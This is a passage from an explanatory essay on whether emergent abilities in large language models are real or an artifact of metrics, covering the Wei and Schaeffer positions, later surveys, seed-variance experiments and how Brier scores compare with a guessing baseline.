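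Both sides also agree that loss on general text falls smoothly with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues start their derivation from this, and Wei, in *Some intuitions about large language models*, treats the overall loss as a weighted average over a very large number of tasks. He suggests that when the loss falls from 4 to 3, the model's grammar may already have been perfect while its mathematics improves a lot. The same post gives an example of something larger models do and smaller ones don't. When the examples in a prompt have their labels swapped, so that positive reviews are labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive", large models follow the swapped labels, while the performance of small models doesn't change.

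Wei is known as the mirage paper's main opponent, but he concedes some ground on sharpness. He calls it reasonable in theory that every curve would look smooth with enough model sizes, since one extra parameter is unlikely to take a model from 50% to 90%. He doesn't accept that the logarithmic scale on the size axis creates the jumps, because when he redrew one of the 2022 graphs on an ordinary scale, the spike between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters remained. His main reply is that performance stays flat below some size and then starts to rise, and that nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part. This argument would hold even if the rise were perfectly smooth. The prediction paper, from the group behind the mirage paper, also describes specific capabilities as hard to predict, so the two sides disagree less about forecasting than the word "mirage" implies.

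### What they have said since

In 2023, Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the choice of metric alone caused the mirage. He was much less certain in September 2024, when he said in a podcast interview, Imbue's *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024), that "the jury is definitely still out" on whether the abrupt changes come from the models or from how researchers test them. Discussing follow-up work on whether emergent abilities can occur, he said "maybe you can" get them. He thought the paper's biggest lesson was one that people who believe in emergent abilities could also accept, which is that anyone predicting a model's capabilities has to consider together how the model improves, which metric they use and how much test data they have.

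The February 2025 version of the prediction paper is also more cautious. In it, Schaeffer, Miranda, Koyejo and their co-authors write that unpredictable changes "can be artifacts of researchers' analyses". They also refer to earlier work showing that metrics such as the Brier score "can hide emergent behavior at times". This may just be loose phrasing, but "hide" implies that the jump is real and the smooth curve conceals it, whereas the abstract of the mirage paper attributes the jump to the choice of metric.

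The latest statement found from Wei is his 2024 slides, where he still presents emergent abilities as a standard feature of language models.

Later writers mostly treat the question as open. In Berti and colleagues' summary, continuous metrics smooth some jumps, but other discontinuities persist. They would rather settle the debate by finding a mechanism inside the model that explains the ability, and they note that nobody has tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list in this way. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes, yet it describes the mirage critique as foundational because not every steep curve is a phase transition. It also credits Schaeffer and colleagues with a call to look inside models, but that call is hard to find in the NeurIPS text, where their recommendations concern metrics, test size, statistical controls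 and access to models.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the underlying metrics follow a "smooth, predictable power law", but Wei's phonetic task is a counterexample. Even the Stanford reading group's slides, which flatly answer "no", end with doubts. The speaker notes that some benchmarks matter, that phase transitions are common in mathematics and statistics, and that the argument needs an underlying scaling law.

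### How many jumps are artifacts

Nobody has counted. In his slides, Wei sorts 202 BIG-Bench tasks by the shape of their accuracy curves:

| Shape of the curve | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Emergent | 33% |
| Smoothly increasing | 29% |
| Flat | 22% |
| Not correlated with scale | 13% |
| Worse with scale | 2.5% |

The first row comes to about 67 tasks. Because the curves show accuracy, the table can't show how many of those jumps would remain under another metric. The mirage paper's figure of more than 92% doesn't answer this either, since a jump can appear under a harsh metric even if the metric didn't cause it. A proper count would require the models' answers on every task, a second metric chosen in advance and enough questions to rule out luck.

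The count also depends on what qualifies as a jump. Berti and colleagues say that Schaeffer and colleagues required an emergence score above 100, and argue that scores from 20 to 100 might reasonably qualify too. Berti and colleagues' own example, four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, has an emergence score of 8.5, so it would not meet even the lower threshold of 20. The mirage paper's finding doesn't depend on the cutoff alone, though, because the hand-labelled data gave a similar result.

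Zhao and co-authors (2026), whose work Berti and colleagues describe, suggest that a curve with one model at each size is the wrong way to measure emergence. They trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size on tasks such as counting, varying only the random seed. Near the size where the ability appeared, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. If that share is 10% at one size, 40% at the next and 80% at the third, a developer who trains one model at each size has a 43% chance of seeing two failures followed by a success, which looks like sudden emergence. The jump between those particular models is real, but with different seeds it could have come earlier or not at all. The researchers also partly reset two small Qwen language models and retrained them with 80 seeds, and the split in those runs remained under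 a continuous metric.

Sun and Wang (2025), also covered in Berti and colleagues' survey, compared 1,186 published models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on another six, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. This is good evidence that capabilities don't appear at one model size across the whole field, but weak evidence against jumps within a model family, because pooling families that each jump at a different size would produce a gradual curve.

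### Which metric should count

Both sides accept that whether an ability counts as emergent depends on what people want to know. Wei considers a user who needs the right answer, and Miranda considers a scientist who needs a smoother metric. The user and the scientist could reasonably use different metrics for the same model, so more experiments won't necessarily end this disagreement.

People who agree on a continuous metric can still disagree about how to read it. In Du and co-authors' experiment, the Brier score was already improving before the threshold. They still counted those models as no better than guessing, because the models had not yet beaten 0.75, the score a model gets on a four-option question by giving every option 25%. A Brier score can improve towards that level without any learning. If a model puts 70% on an option picked at random and 10% on each of the others, its score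 averages 1.02. As it becomes less confident in its random picks, its score falls smoothly towards 0.75.

Such a curve can accurately be called either smooth or a threshold. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that the debate is also about how a metric's values compare with a baseline for the task, not only about whether the metric is continuous. The smooth Brier curves for LaMDA in the mirage paper need the same comparison, since a falling Brier score is progress on the task only once it is better than the score from guessing.
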